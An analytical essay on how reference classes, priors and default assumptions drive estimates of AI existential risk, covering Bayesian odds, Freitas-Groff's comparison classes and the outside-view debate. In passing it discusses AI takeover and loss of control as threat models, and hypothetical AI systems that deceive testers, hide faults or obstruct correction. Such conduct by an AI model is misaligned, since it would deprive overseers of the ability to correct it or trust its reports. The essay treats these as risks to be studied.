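# How reference classes and default assumptions shape estimates of AI catastrophe risk

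## How a starting point becomes a probability

Some researchers think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, either because people misuse it or because the systems escape human control. The worst outcome they consider is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Both they and their critics estimate the probability of such outcomes, and people who divide money and attention among dangers use these estimates to compare AI with pandemics or nuclear war. The estimates vary widely, and those of sceptical and concerned forecasters have stayed far apart even after the two groups studied each other's arguments.

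AI has never caused a catastrophe of this kind, so forecasters can't base an estimate on how often it has happened. They often start instead from a reference class, a set of past cases they consider similar, and its base rate, the frequency of the outcome within that set. Or they may start from a default hypothesis, an assumption of safety or of danger that they hold until argument or evidence overturns it.

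The initial probability matters more in estimates of existential risk than in most sciences. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard. They note that a poor initial probability usually does little harm because later evidence keeps correcting it, but evidence on existential risk is sparse, which makes the initial probability "disproportionately important". Using the same method does little to bring estimates closer together. They describe two estimates of the chance that experiments making influenza viruses more dangerous would set off a global pandemic. Both used the same simple model, a laboratory infection combined with a failure of biosecurity, but they differed by a factor of more than ten million.

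### One event, many classes

About 2.4 million of the roughly 275 million Americans alive on 1 January 2000 died during the year, or 0.87%. Among the 16.6 million who were 75 or older, about 1.36 million died, or 8.2%. Both figures come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003). An American who was 78 that day belonged to both groups, so the estimate of their chance of dying that year is more than nine times higher if it is based on the older group.

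Almost everyone would pick the older group here, because it is closer to the case and still very large. The logician John Venn, who wrote the classic statement of the problem in the nineteenth century, thought that easy cases like this one hide the difficulty. Any person or event has an indefinite number of properties and so belongs to an indefinite number of classes, and logic does not determine which one to use. The problem is mild when the classes nest inside one another. A narrower class resembles the case more closely but holds fewer instances, so one narrows the class until it has too few to give a stable frequency.

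Choosing a reference class is harder when two classes overlap and neither contains the other. Venn imagined that living in Madeira harms nine in ten English people but helps nine in ten people with consumption (tuberculosis). Both statistics can be true, but they don't settle whether a consumptive Englishman should go, because consumptive English people might nearly all die there or nearly all recover. Venn would have relied on the statistic for people with consumption, because the state of the man's lungs probably affects his health more than his birthplace does. He admitted that this judgment drew on knowledge from outside the two statistics.

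AI looks like the Madeira case. It is a new technology, a commercial product, a military asset and perhaps a new kind of agent. None of these classes contains the others, and no past case belongs to all four.

Hans Reichenbach (1938), in *Probability and Induction*, held that a probability always describes a frequency in some class, so estimating one requires choosing a class. His example was a man of forty with tuberculosis, whose chance of dying could be estimated from the record for men of forty or the record for people with tuberculosis. Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. He also had to explain why a frequency should matter to someone who cares about this one patient. He argued that a person who always bets on the more frequent outcome will be right most often in the long run, and that for events that never repeat, the long run is the whole series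 of that person's decisions. This argument fits existential catastrophe badly because it relies on being able to keep betting after a loss, and extinction would end the series.

The reference class problem affects theories that define probability as frequency, and the philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that versions of it also affect theories that count equally possible cases and theories that treat probability as logical support, a physical tendency or a person's degree of belief. He conceded that some variants of these theories avoid the problem, but said they constrain probabilities so little that it is unclear why anyone should act on them. For example, a theory that requires only that a person's degrees of belief be consistent with one another has no reference class problem, but it also offers no grounds for criticising somebody who puts the probability of AI catastrophe at one in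 a billion, or at 99%.

Hájek thought that treating every probability as conditional solves part of the puzzle. The patient has one chance of dying given his age and another given his disease, and there is no further fact about his "real" chance. But Hájek granted that someone who must form a belief or make a decision still has to choose which condition to use. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) similarly argues that replacing physical tendencies with degrees of belief solves nothing, because the hard part is working out which objective considerations should constrain the belief. According to *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, purely statistical tools can keep the problem small across a large batch of individual predictions, but they cannot settle any single case. They therefore cannot settle the probability of AI catastrophe, which is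 a single case.

People also make choices before they pick a reference class. Höltgen (2026) argues in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that every probability depends on a simplified description that somebody chose. Doctors told the actor Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, presumably because they classed her with women who carry a particular gene mutation, and other doctors might have used another category. Somebody must also define the event. How much drizzle still counts as "no rain" depends partly on what people care about, and so does what counts as a "catastrophe". If one person estimates the chance of extinction and another the chance of a million deaths, they can publish very different numbers while agreeing on every fact.

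### Bayes' rule in odds form

A base rate is usually only a starting point, because the estimator also knows things about the particular case. The prior is the probability someone assigns before considering a given body of evidence. Bayes' rule determines how far that evidence should move the prior, and the rule is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A racehorse with odds of 7 to 5 in favour of winning has a 7/12 chance.

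The other ingredient is the likelihood ratio: how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Then

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose two people examine the same evidence about AI and agree that it is ten times as probable in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that is not. One of them starts at 0.1%, which is odds of 1 to 999. Multiplying by ten gives odds of 10 to 999, which is a probability of 10/1009, or about 1%. The other starts at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying by ten gives odds of 10 to 4, which is a probability of 10/14, or about 71%. Both calculations are correct, and the results differ only because the starting points do. The table repeats the calculation for evidence of other strengths, including evidence that points towards safety.

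| Likelihood ratio of the evidence | Starting from 0.1% | Starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 (favours safety) | 0.01% | 2.4% |
| 1 (uninformative) | 0.1% | 20% |
| 10 | 1% | 71% |
| 100 | 9% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 99.6% |

Evidence whose strength both people accept cannot change the ratio between their odds, so in every row the second person's odds remain about 250 times the first person's. But a likelihood ratio of 10 widens the gap between their probabilities from about 20 percentage points to about 70. To reach a 50% probability of catastrophe, the person who began at 20% needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4, and the person who began at 0.1% needs a ratio of 999.

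The choice of reference class sets the starting probability, so it can greatly change the estimate reached from the same evidence. In a standard example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayes' Theorem*, a man named Joe tests positive for heroin. The test detects 95% of users and wrongly flags 10% of non-users, so the likelihood ratio is 9.5. Joe is a random member of a population in which 3% use heroin, and the positive result raises the probability that he uses it to only 22.7%. Had he come from a population in which 20% use it, the same result would have raised the probability to about 70%.

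Real disputes about AI are messier than this for two reasons. First, Joe's test has known error rates, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that when likelihoods are known in this way, any disagreement over what a result means must come from the priors. Nobody has error rates for AI catastrophe. People who disagree about the final probability may also disagree about how much more likely a model is to deceive its testers in a world headed for disaster than in one that is not, and the two disagreements are hard to separate. Second, the same evidence can be counted twice. A prior should leave out the evidence that will later be used to update it. Someone who picks the reference class "technologies whose own makers warned about them" has already used the warnings to set the prior, and should not update on them again.

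### A default as belief, as rule of debate and as rule of action

A prior is a probability that evidence raises or lowers by degrees, while a default hypothesis is a statement, such as "advanced AI will be safe", that people accept until something overturns it. People who adopt a default hypothesis may be doing any of three different things, and mixing up the three causes much of the trouble in this subject.

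They may be reporting a belief, in which case the default is shorthand for a prior close to zero or one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* interprets the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence to mean that an initially implausible hypothesis needs strong evidence to become credible, such as evidence with the likelihood ratio of 999 above. Improbability alone makes a claim extraordinary in this sense, regardless of how terrible the claimed outcome would be.

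Or they may be laying down a rule of debate that gives one side the burden of proof. If that side fails to make its case, the other side's position stands. In a criminal court, for example, a juror who thinks the defendant is 80% likely to be guilty should still acquit, but acquitting does not reduce that probability to zero. The astronomer Carl Sagan proposed a burden of this kind in a remark that Beard and colleagues quote at the start of their review. He wanted higher standards of evidence for apocalyptic predictions than for claims with less at stake, whereas the stakes play no part in the Bayesian version of the maxim.

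A rule of action is different again, because someone can reasonably act as if an event will happen while believing that it probably won't. Reichenbach imagined a friend who will arrive by train with a probability of one third. He thought it better to go to the station, because leaving the friend to arrive alone is so much worse than a wasted trip. If the probability were one in a hundred, he would stay at home. Going makes sense when the probability of arrival times the harm of missing the friend exceeds the probability of no arrival times the harm of a wasted trip. At one third, missing the friend must be more than twice as bad as a wasted trip, and at one in a hundred, more than 99 times as bad.

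Under Sagan's rule, high stakes therefore raise the amount of evidence a prediction of catastrophe needs before people take it seriously, while under Reichenbach's they lower the probability at which a precaution is worth taking. A person can consistently accept both rules by taking precautions against a disaster without claiming that it will happen.

Errors come from switching between these uses mid-argument. "Nobody has proved that AI is dangerous, so the risk is negligible" treats an unmet burden of proof as evidence of low risk, as if an acquittal showed innocence. "A mistake here would be irreversible, so we should assume the worst" is a reasonable argument for precautions, but not for reporting a probability of 50%. Anyone who reports 50% for that reason, and then multiplies it by the size of the harm to decide what to do, has counted the stakes twice.

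### Three meanings of "hidden value judgment"

A low starting point suits people who want to build AI quickly, and a high one suits people who want to restrict it. Each camp can therefore accuse the other of smuggling its politics into its probabilities. The accusation that a starting point contains a hidden value judgment has at least three meanings, and they need different evidence:

- (a) A preference caused the choice.
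- (b) Nobody could justify the choice without appeal to a preference.
- (c) The choice favours one side's policy, whatever the motive behind it.

Meaning (a) is a question of psychology. Sometimes the person admits the motive. Beard and colleagues report that Hellman, who estimated the probability of nuclear war, openly selected evidence so as not to seem "alarmist", which pushed the estimate down. Without an admission, it would help to know whether the person would have chosen differently if the other side had stood to gain. Even if the motive is proven, the number may still be right, because a person can pick the best available reference class for a bad reason.

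Whether (b) holds is a philosophical question, and it would arise even if every forecaster were disinterested. Establishing (b) requires showing that epistemic grounds, meaning reasons that bear on whether a belief is true or accurate, are not enough to settle the choice. Venn's point that we cannot choose the class by logic does not show this. He settled the Madeira case with a judgment about lungs and birthplaces, which is neither logic nor preference, and similar knowledge might narrow the choice for AI as well. Höltgen says that values help to define the event, but this does not establish (b) either. Someone may ask how likely extinction is because they care about it, and the answer could still rest on evidence alone.

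Anyone can check (c) by looking at who quotes the number, but it proves neither of the others. An accurate forecast of heavy rain helps the people who want to cancel the match, whatever the forecaster hoped for and however good the instruments were. If a forecaster's choices of reference class all help the same camp, that is a reason to look into motives. It is weak evidence by itself, because a forecaster who was right would leave the same pattern if the facts favoured that camp.

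## What different comparison classes say about AI

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Zach Freitas-Groff made what he believed was the first attempt to collect reference classes for catastrophe from superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. He used six classes to estimate the probability of human extinction and the share of humanity's resources that AI would come to control, which he called takeover. Depending on how he combined the classes, the probability of extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, and the share of resources from 5% to 60%. He called the work rough and told readers to adjust the numbers rather than adopt them.

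The table gives his figures for the first fifty years after superhuman AI arrives. For consumer products, the extinction columns refer to serious defects instead. For past inventions, the last column gives the probability that an invention transforms the world.

| Class | Extinction: range | Extinction: arithmetic mean | Control: range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species | 0 to 67% | 6.7% | almost 0 to 50% |
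| Known extinction threats | 0 to 0.056% | 0.005% | no estimate |
| Past inventions | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% | 1.3% to 18% |
| Governments and corporations | no estimate | no estimate | 4.7% to 50% |
| AI systems up to 2023 | 0 to about 0.5% | 0.07% | 34% to 69% |
| Consumer products | almost 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% | no estimate |

### The six classes

Freitas-Groff gave the most weight to cases in which a much more capable species appears among existing ones. Humans are the clearest example. About half of all species of megafauna (very large animals such as mammoths) and 67% of the genera (groups of related species) died out soon after people arrived. He also included mammals that people brought to islands. Each new predator raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, but new herbivores did not raise it. An obvious difference is that hunting and disease killed many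 of these animals, and AI might threaten people in neither way. He answered that both are examples of a newcomer using its surroundings without regard to its neighbours.

The class with the next most weight was known threats to human survival for which somebody has estimated a probability with at least some data, such as asteroids, exploding stars, nuclear war and biological attack. The highest fifty-year figure, 0.056%, is for bioterrorism that kills everyone. Nobody has ever carried out an attack near that scale, so the figure comes from assuming that the sizes of attacks follow a particular mathematical curve and extrapolating. Freitas-Groff expected this class to give too low an estimate for AI, because killing everyone by accident is hard and a system that pursues goals could do it more easily than an asteroid could. But he also thought the estimate might be too high, because scientists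 have examined these threats and confirmed that they could cause extinction, which nobody has done for AI.

The most obvious class for AI is inventions. Freitas-Groff went through a list of historic inventions and picked out those that somebody at the time could reasonably have feared would end humanity. None of them did. But the estimate depends heavily on how many inventions he counted, and he had to judge centuries later which ones would have looked frightening.

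One comparison class treats governments and corporations as already more intelligent than any one person, because they pool thousands of minds. Government spending is about 44% of economic output in the United States, and companies hold more than half of the world's assets. But these organisations consist of people, who often hand over their resources willingly, and it is hard to separate an organisation's property from its members'. Freitas-Groff didn't use this class to estimate extinction risk. He considered counting the languages and ways of working that have disappeared under modern states and firms, but decided that most of this was absorption, since the people lived on.

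For the class of existing AI systems, he used a public database of incidents going back to 1982. It held at most a few dozen cases in which AI had killed anyone, and he tried to extrapolate from these to an incident that kills eight billion people. The estimated chance was zero with a bell curve and as high as 1 in 10,000 a year with a curve that allows for rare giant events. None of the curves passed a statistical test of fit. (Fifty years at 1 in 10,000 gives the 0.5% in the table. His own summary lists 0.104%, which is the ten-year figure.) He called the class uninformative about extinction and expected its figures to be too low for more powerful systems. He found it more informative about control, because existing trends in automation already pointed to AI doing much of the economy's work.

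Consumer products also gave a very wide range, from the 58.5% of car models recalled within fifty years to his estimate of about a 1 in 5 billion chance of dying from recalled meat. Recall rates also depend on how strict a society is about safety, so a country that becomes stricter will appear to have more defective cars. Even a lethal defect in a car kills a few people rather than everyone. He ranked this class as the second least informative, ahead only of existing AI systems.

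### Choices inside a single class

Two people who agree on the species class can still get very different numbers from the same facts, depending on which species they include. Humans wiped out half of the megafauna species, but as far as Freitas-Groff could tell, the other seven living species of great ape wiped out nothing. The average is therefore 6.25% across great apes and 0.11% across all primates, of which there are about 450 species.

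He then had to average the results. The arithmetic mean of everything in the class is 6.69%, while the geometric mean is 0.524%, almost thirteen times lower. To see why, take just the figures for humans (50%) and primates (0.11%). Their arithmetic mean is 25%, because the larger number dominates. The geometric mean, which he calculated by multiplying the odds and taking the root, is about 3.2%, because it treats a tenfold difference as equally important whether it occurs near 50% or near zero. It also breaks down when any estimate is exactly zero, so he replaced the zeros with the next smallest value. (His detailed tables put the two means for this class at 8.24% and 0.907%, so even the version of the spreadsheet matters a little.)

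Freitas-Groff also had to choose a timescale, and mixed two assumptions. Humans took tens of thousands of years to wipe out the megafauna. If AI moves at the pace of a biological species, the human record implies roughly no extinctions in the first fifty years. If the pace instead depends on the amount of computation, and AI soon performs as much as all human brains did over that period, the whole effect arrives within fifty years.

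The choice of outcome to measure matters as much as the choice of comparison class. Humans use about half of the world's land, but only 15% of its surface including oceans. People and their domesticated animals make up 4% of animal biomass and 0.016% of all biomass. All four figures are measures of how much the newly intelligent species controls, and the largest is about 3,000 times the smallest.

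Across all six classes, Freitas-Groff's mean probabilities of extinction by 2070 were 0.03% and 4%, and almost all of the gap comes from using a geometric or an arithmetic mean. For control by AI, the means were 16% and 26%. He was surprised that control was so much more probable, but the measure includes worlds in which AI runs most of the economy on people's behalf and everyone is better off. It therefore can't be used as the probability of an existential catastrophe, and extinction alone is too narrow. He thought that AI confining people to Earth could be ten times as likely as extinction, and that the true existential risk should lie between his two ranges.

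### No extinctions in n inventions

No invention has caused human extinction so far, which gives a frequency of zero. But an airline that has never had a crash can still have one, so it would be wrong to read the probability straight off the record. Statisticians usually treat each invention as a trial with the same unknown probability p of causing extinction. They choose a prior for p and then update it on n trials without an extinction. If the prior comes from a standard family called beta distributions, written Beta(a, b), the estimate afterwards is

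a / (a + b + n)

The prior works like imaginary earlier data, with *a* extinctions among *a* + *b* inventions. Freitas-Groff used Beta(0.5, 0.5), a common choice for assuming as little as possible, which makes the formula 0.5/(*n* + 1). Counting broad categories of threatening invention gave him 4.5% over ten years (*n* = 10), and counting the inventions one by one gave 0.5% (*n* ≈ 90). A third method took the share of today's emerging technologies that people plausibly accuse of threatening extinction and applied it to the past. It gave 5.9%, equivalent to seven or eight inventions.

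Other priors give different estimates. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every value of p as equally probable and gives 1/(n + 2). The last row of the table uses a prior with an average of 0.1% and the weight of ten observations.

| Prior | 10 threatening inventions | 100 threatening inventions |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), uniform | 8.3% | 1.0% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| Beta(0.1, 0.1) | 1.0% | 0.1% |
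| Beta(0.01, 9.99) | 0.05% | 0.009% |

So a perfect safety record is compatible with estimates that differ by a factor of about 900. In most statistical work the choice among the first three priors hardly matters, because the data soon outweigh it. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows that it matters a great deal when the event has never happened. The paper's example is a new contrast agent, a substance radiologists inject before a scan, that had caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The uniform prior puts the next patient's risk at about 0.6%. But doctors knew that the old agent caused such reactions in 0.15% of patients and had no reason to think the new one was much worse. With a prior based on that knowledge, the estimate fell to 0.022%.

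Priors that look neutral can also imply absurd beliefs. Winkler and colleagues point out that symmetrical priors put half of their probability on values of p above 50%. Applied to frightening technologies, such a prior gives even odds that the chance of one exterminating humanity is above 50%. Freitas-Groff suggested treating the result as an upper bound, since it ignores everything else people know, including that humans have survived for hundreds of thousands of years. Engineers take a similar approach when they estimate failure rates for parts that have never failed. In *Zero failure data*, Atwood and Vaurio (2014) class estimates from such priors as pessimistic and note that data from similar equipment often give more accurate ones. For AI, choosing "similar equipment" means choosing another reference class, and that choice is also disputed.

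Picking the highest plausible figure to be safe can backfire, because guarding against one kind of error can make another more likely. One of the three statisticians had a newborn daughter who tested positive for a metabolic disorder, in a screening programme that had produced no false positives in about 13,000 babies. The chance that she was ill came out at 1.8% with a cautiously high estimate of the false positive rate, compared with 5.3% using the statisticians' best estimate.

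The fact that no invention has yet ended humanity also rules out less than one might expect. If each of ten categories of invention had carried a 37% chance of ending humanity, there would still have been about a 1% chance that none did. Freitas-Groff reported 37% as an extreme upper limit, and the limit was 4.9% when inventions were counted individually. Statisticians usually use a shortcut called the "rule of three", which sets a 95% upper limit at about 3/n, or 3% for a hundred inventions. *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) found that among the common "uninformative" priors, only the uniform prior and one other agree with this rule, so quoting it alongside an estimate from Beta(0.5, 0.5) mixes results from different priors.

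All of these calculations assume that every invention on the list has the same p, which is doubtful. Gunpowder and engineered viruses are too different to treat as samples from the same population, and adding a few dozen old inventions that nobody fears anymore lowers the estimate for AI without providing any information about AI.

### What each class assumes about causes

Venn chose between his two Madeira statistics by asking which fact about the man was more likely to affect his health. The same approach works for choosing a comparison class for AI, because a base rate applies to a new case only if the causes that produced it are also present in that case.

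The species class rests on the claim that greater intelligence brings control. In the best-known version of the argument, the philosopher Nick Bostrom says that gorillas are stronger than people, but their fate now depends more on people than on gorillas because people have cleverer brains. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has pointed out a gap in this argument, since chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. So the human record applies to AI only if the difference between AI and people is of the kind that separates humans from other animals, and if intelligence (rather than hands, numbers or a long accumulation of culture) gave humans their power. The AI must also have goals that conflict with human survival. People design AI, whereas gorillas had no influence over the design of humans, but how much this helps depends on how well people can control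 what AI ends up pursuing.

Many arguments for AI risk rely on the general thesis that almost any goal gives an intelligent agent reasons to preserve itself and acquire resources. Freitas-Groff notes that the thesis, if true, should also hold for clever animals, and most of them have not driven any species to extinction. This is some evidence against the thesis, though its defenders can reply that apes never became capable enough to act on such reasons.

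The technology class relies on a different claim, that societies adapt to new inventions and correct what goes wrong. Cars and drugs fit this claim well. According to Freitas-Groff's data, nearly all their serious defects come to light within ten years, and the makers or regulators can then withdraw the product. The claim carries over to AI only if early failures are visible and small enough to survive, and if people can then switch off or change the systems and do so before a larger failure occurs. Cars can't resist a recall, so their record would be weak evidence about an AI system that could hide its faults or obstruct correction. But if AI remains a set of products that companies test, sell and replace, the species record loses its relevance.

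One piece of the animal evidence supports both claims. Between 62% and 80% of megafauna disappeared in the Americas and Australia, where humans arrived suddenly, compared with 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia, perhaps because the animals there had evolved alongside humans and had time to adapt. If so, how fast AI arrives matters under either reference class, and someone who expects decades of gradual change can accept the species comparison and still use the lower range.

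### The dispute over the outside view

Psychologists call the use of reference classes the "outside view". The case for it began in the 1970s, when the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was leading a team writing a textbook on decision making for Israeli schools. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman recalls asking everyone to estimate how long the rest would take, and the answers clustered around two years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert about similar teams. The expert said that about 40% had never finished and that none of the others had taken less than seven years. The expert had known this all along but had still guessed about two years, and the book ended up taking eight.

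The team had taken the inside view, forecasting from their own plan and progress. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argued that decision makers generally treat their problems as unique and neglect the statistics of the past, which makes them too optimistic about their plans. They thought that, given equal skill, the outside view is much more likely to produce a realistic estimate. But Kahneman said the reference class must be "properly chosen", and he regarded the accuracy of the forecast for his own textbook as a fluke.

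AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2010), in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, accepted evidence that past results can predict better than people's own forecasts, but denied that it covers AI. In the studies he discussed, students predicted that they would finish their essays ten days early and actually finished one day early, as they had before. Past results worked well there because each new essay was much like the earlier ones. He argued that AI has no such set of similar past cases. The economist Robin Hanson compared AI to the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which brought faster growth, and extrapolated to an economy that doubles every week or two. Another writer classed AI with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which allegedly have a success rate of zero. Yudkowsky said that if he had to compare AI to anything, he would choose the origin of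 life.

Yudkowsky called this exchange "reference class tennis" because each side puts forward its favourite class and nobody can win until the event has happened. He objected most to using a class to end the argument, as if considering how self-improving AI might work could only make a forecast worse. He preferred weak and vague predictions from causal reasoning. Hanson replied that he had spent a great deal of time on Yudkowsky's arguments and was hardly trying to stop the conversation. He thought that forecasts from reference classes and from causal reasoning differ by degree, and that the real question is whether the concepts they use have a good track record. This describes the disagreement well but gives no way to settle it, because "intelligence" and "growth mode" both have short records.

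Yudkowsky's barrel suggests that a new case should differ from the members of its reference class no more than they differ from one another. The species class fails this test because great apes resemble each other far more than any of them resembles a computer program. Car recalls fail for the same reason. The class of all threatening inventions may pass, but only because its members have so little in common, which makes the class a poor guide to any of them.

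Narayanan and Kapoor argue from the opposite side, doubting that governments should act on forecasts of AI extinction at all, but reach a similar conclusion in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They place events on a spectrum of predictability. Past coin tosses predict the next one very well, and insurers' estimates of car accident risk might vary by 20% depending on the data they use. Wars and treaties are harder to predict, and extinction from AI is harder still. They argue that animal extinctions and the industrial revolution provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. This is a strong objection to treating a base rate as a finished estimate, but it doesn't favour a low number over a high one, because it rules out reassuring base rates as well as alarming ones.

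In 2021 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo proposed dropping the term "outside view" because people were using it for extrapolating trends, deferring to experts, averaging several models and distrusting ideas that sound like science fiction. Experiments support the use of reference classes in suitable cases, and he thought the shared name gave these other methods credibility they hadn't earned. He didn't object to most of these methods, but wanted people to name the one they were using. Some readers thought it would be enough to say "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", to acknowledge that there are others.

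In *The Outside View isn't magic*, Armstrong (2017) thought that disputes over which reference class to use stop once somebody has a good causal model. For example, schools rewarded for test scores tend to raise the scores without teaching more. We understand why, so nobody needs to argue about which past reforms to compare them with. No such model exists for AI catastrophe, but the conditions behind the species and technology classes show what it would have to explain.

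Freitas-Groff replied to the critics that a reference class should be a starting point for discussion, and that even a wide spread is informative. Some classes are more plausible than others, and the spread shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or a low number. He concluded that probabilities of extinction in the single digits or low double digits fit the record comfortably, while much higher ones require a very particular selection of cases. His claim about the higher probabilities is weaker than it looks, because his six classes are one person's list, not a sample of all possible classes, and adding the origin of life or failed prophecies would have changed the spread. The spread is still useful for finding out what somebody believes. A forecaster who says 50% is probably relying on the megafauna and should explain why the chimpanzees don't count, while one who says 1 in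 10,000 is probably relying on asteroids and pandemics and should explain why AI's ability to pursue a goal makes no difference.

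## Failed predictions of doom and of slow progress

People who dismiss AI risk often appeal to failed prophecies, a reference class missing from Freitas-Groff's list. They argue that people have predicted the end of the world for thousands of years, that every prediction whose date has passed was wrong, and that those who now expect AI to end the world are therefore probably wrong too.

In one version of this argument, taw, a contributor to the internet forum LessWrong, compared expectations about advanced AI with beliefs in the coming of a new world. Yudkowsky responded in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. Taw included both good and evil new worlds, so the comparison counts against people who expect AI to bring paradise as much as against people who expect it to kill everyone. Other contributors replied that one could just as well class the arrival of advanced AI with enormous changes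 in society, many of which have happened, including farming and factories.

A broader version of the argument is based on past fears about new technology, not just predictions of the end of the world. In *The doomers were right*, algon33 describes fears that television would destroy reading, that coffee shops would destroy the social order and that machines would put textile workers out of work. The argument concludes that, because the world survived and prospered, we should be wary of anyone who wants to halt a new technology. algon33 cites the AI researcher Yann LeCun as making this argument. Academic philosophers have paid it little attention. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) analysed the three sceptical arguments they thought most popular, including the complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, but the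 argument from failed predictions was not among them.

In 2024, Scott Alexander replied to the technology version on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, after reading a thread arguing that people once feared coffee, coffee turned out to be safe, and AI will too. He objected that one case proves almost nothing, because everybody already knew that some fears are unfounded. He then tried two stronger versions of the argument. The first was that most technologies turn out fine, but people argue the same way from overpopulation and global cooling, which aren't technologies. The second was that the world never ends, but those two scares were about many people dying, and people have correctly predicted mass deaths before. The coffee example is also weak, because kings feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and people did use them to organise the Glorious Revolution and the French Revolution.

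Alexander admitted that he had once liked an argument with the same flaw, the AI researcher Stuart Russell's story about the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who declared nuclear chain reactions impossible less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. The story refutes anyone who is completely certain that superintelligent AI is impossible, but few people are. Failed predictions of either kind are easy to find, so a single example should hardly change a listener's mind. The coffee argument would work only if someone showed that needless panics outnumber neglected dangers such as tobacco and leaded petrol. Alexander placed that task somewhere between "nobody has done it" and "impossible in principle".

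taw's version avoids part of this objection, since it is about a whole class and not one example. It still needs an argument that the class tells us something about AI.

### What a record of false prophecies measures

The share of warnings that come true is easily confused with the share of technologies that end in disaster. Suppose that 1 in 100 new technologies is disastrous, and that experts warn about 90% of the disastrous ones and 30% of the harmless ones. Out of 10,000 technologies, 100 are disastrous and prompt 90 warnings, while 9,900 are harmless and prompt 2,970. About 97% of the warnings are false. But experts are three times as likely to warn about a disastrous technology as about a harmless one (a likelihood ratio of 3), so a warning raises the probability of disaster from 1% to 2.9%.

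Now suppose the experts warn about every technology, whether or not it is dangerous. Their warnings have a likelihood ratio of 1, so the probability stays at 1%. A poor record can therefore cancel a warning, but it can't push the estimate below where it would be without one. Lowering the estimate that far would require warnings to be more common about safe technologies than about dangerous ones. This is possible, since people may fear the unfamiliar and overlook familiar dangers, but it needs separate evidence.

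The record of prophecies matters mainly for judging how much to trust the people who warn about AI, and that judgment depends on whether religious prophets and engineers belong in the same reference class. Failed religious prophecies are weak evidence about the reliability of engineers. A prophet who calculates the date of the apocalypse from scripture would reach the same date whatever was happening in the world, while an engineer's calculation that a bridge will collapse would have come out differently if the bridge were sound.

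Warnings about AI have something in common with both testable predictions and prophecies. Researchers who give them can point to experiments on existing systems that could have come out the other way. But the central claim is about systems more capable than any that exist, and by the time events could confirm it, it might be too late to act. A sceptic can fairly say that this is also true of prophecies.

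One well-known false alarm about AI came in 2019, when OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini recalls that he represented Google at the time and wanted to argue that this caution was unreasonable. He now says he was basically right but for the wrong reasons, since GPT-2 harmed nobody only because it was so incompetent. He thinks the people who worried about what later tools of this kind might do were correct. Whether GPT-2 counts as a failed prediction therefore depends on whether the warning was about that model or its successors. Carlini's distinction is reasonable, but if every failed warning can be moved to the next model, no evidence could ever count against such warnings. People who give them could avoid this problem by saying in advance what a model would have to be able to do before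 its harmlessness counted as evidence against them.

### Who is left to keep the record

A correct prediction of human extinction would leave nobody to look back on it. Anyone alive to check past predictions of extinction would therefore find that they had all failed, whether each had a one in a million chance of coming true or a one in ten chance.

Physicists met the same difficulty when people feared that a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States might destroy the Earth. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* argues that life's survival on Earth for nearly four billion years doesn't show that cosmic disasters are rare, because observers can only ever find that their own species has survived. The paper proposes an upper limit on the rate of such disasters that avoids this bias, but the limit covers only catastrophes with external causes, so it doesn't help estimate the risk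 from AI.

*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) applies similar reasoning to asteroid impacts and concludes that people tend to underestimate catastrophic risk. For example, if 1,000 planets each had a 50% chance of a huge impact, and observers survived on a tenth of the planets that were hit, there would be observers on about 500 planets without a crater and 50 with one. Only about 9% of the surviving populations would find a crater, so if they estimated the risk from their own histories, they would on average put it at 9% instead of the true 50%.

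A 2010 paper by Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom named this effect the "anthropic shadow". It has several critics. The philosopher Teruji Thomas, who wrote *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), thinks the effect is weaker than its proponents claim. The EA Forum's *Anthropic shadow* lists his paper and other critical work.

Adding 1,000 quieter planets, each with only a 5% chance of an impact, shows why it might be weaker. Of these, 950 are never hit. Observers who find no crater could then be on any of 950 quiet planets or 500 dangerous ones, so the probability that theirs is quiet is 66%. They would have got the same answer by ignoring survival bias and comparing a 95% chance of no impact with a 50% chance. Dangerous planets do have misleading histories, but they also have fewer observers to be misled, and in this example the two effects cancel exactly.

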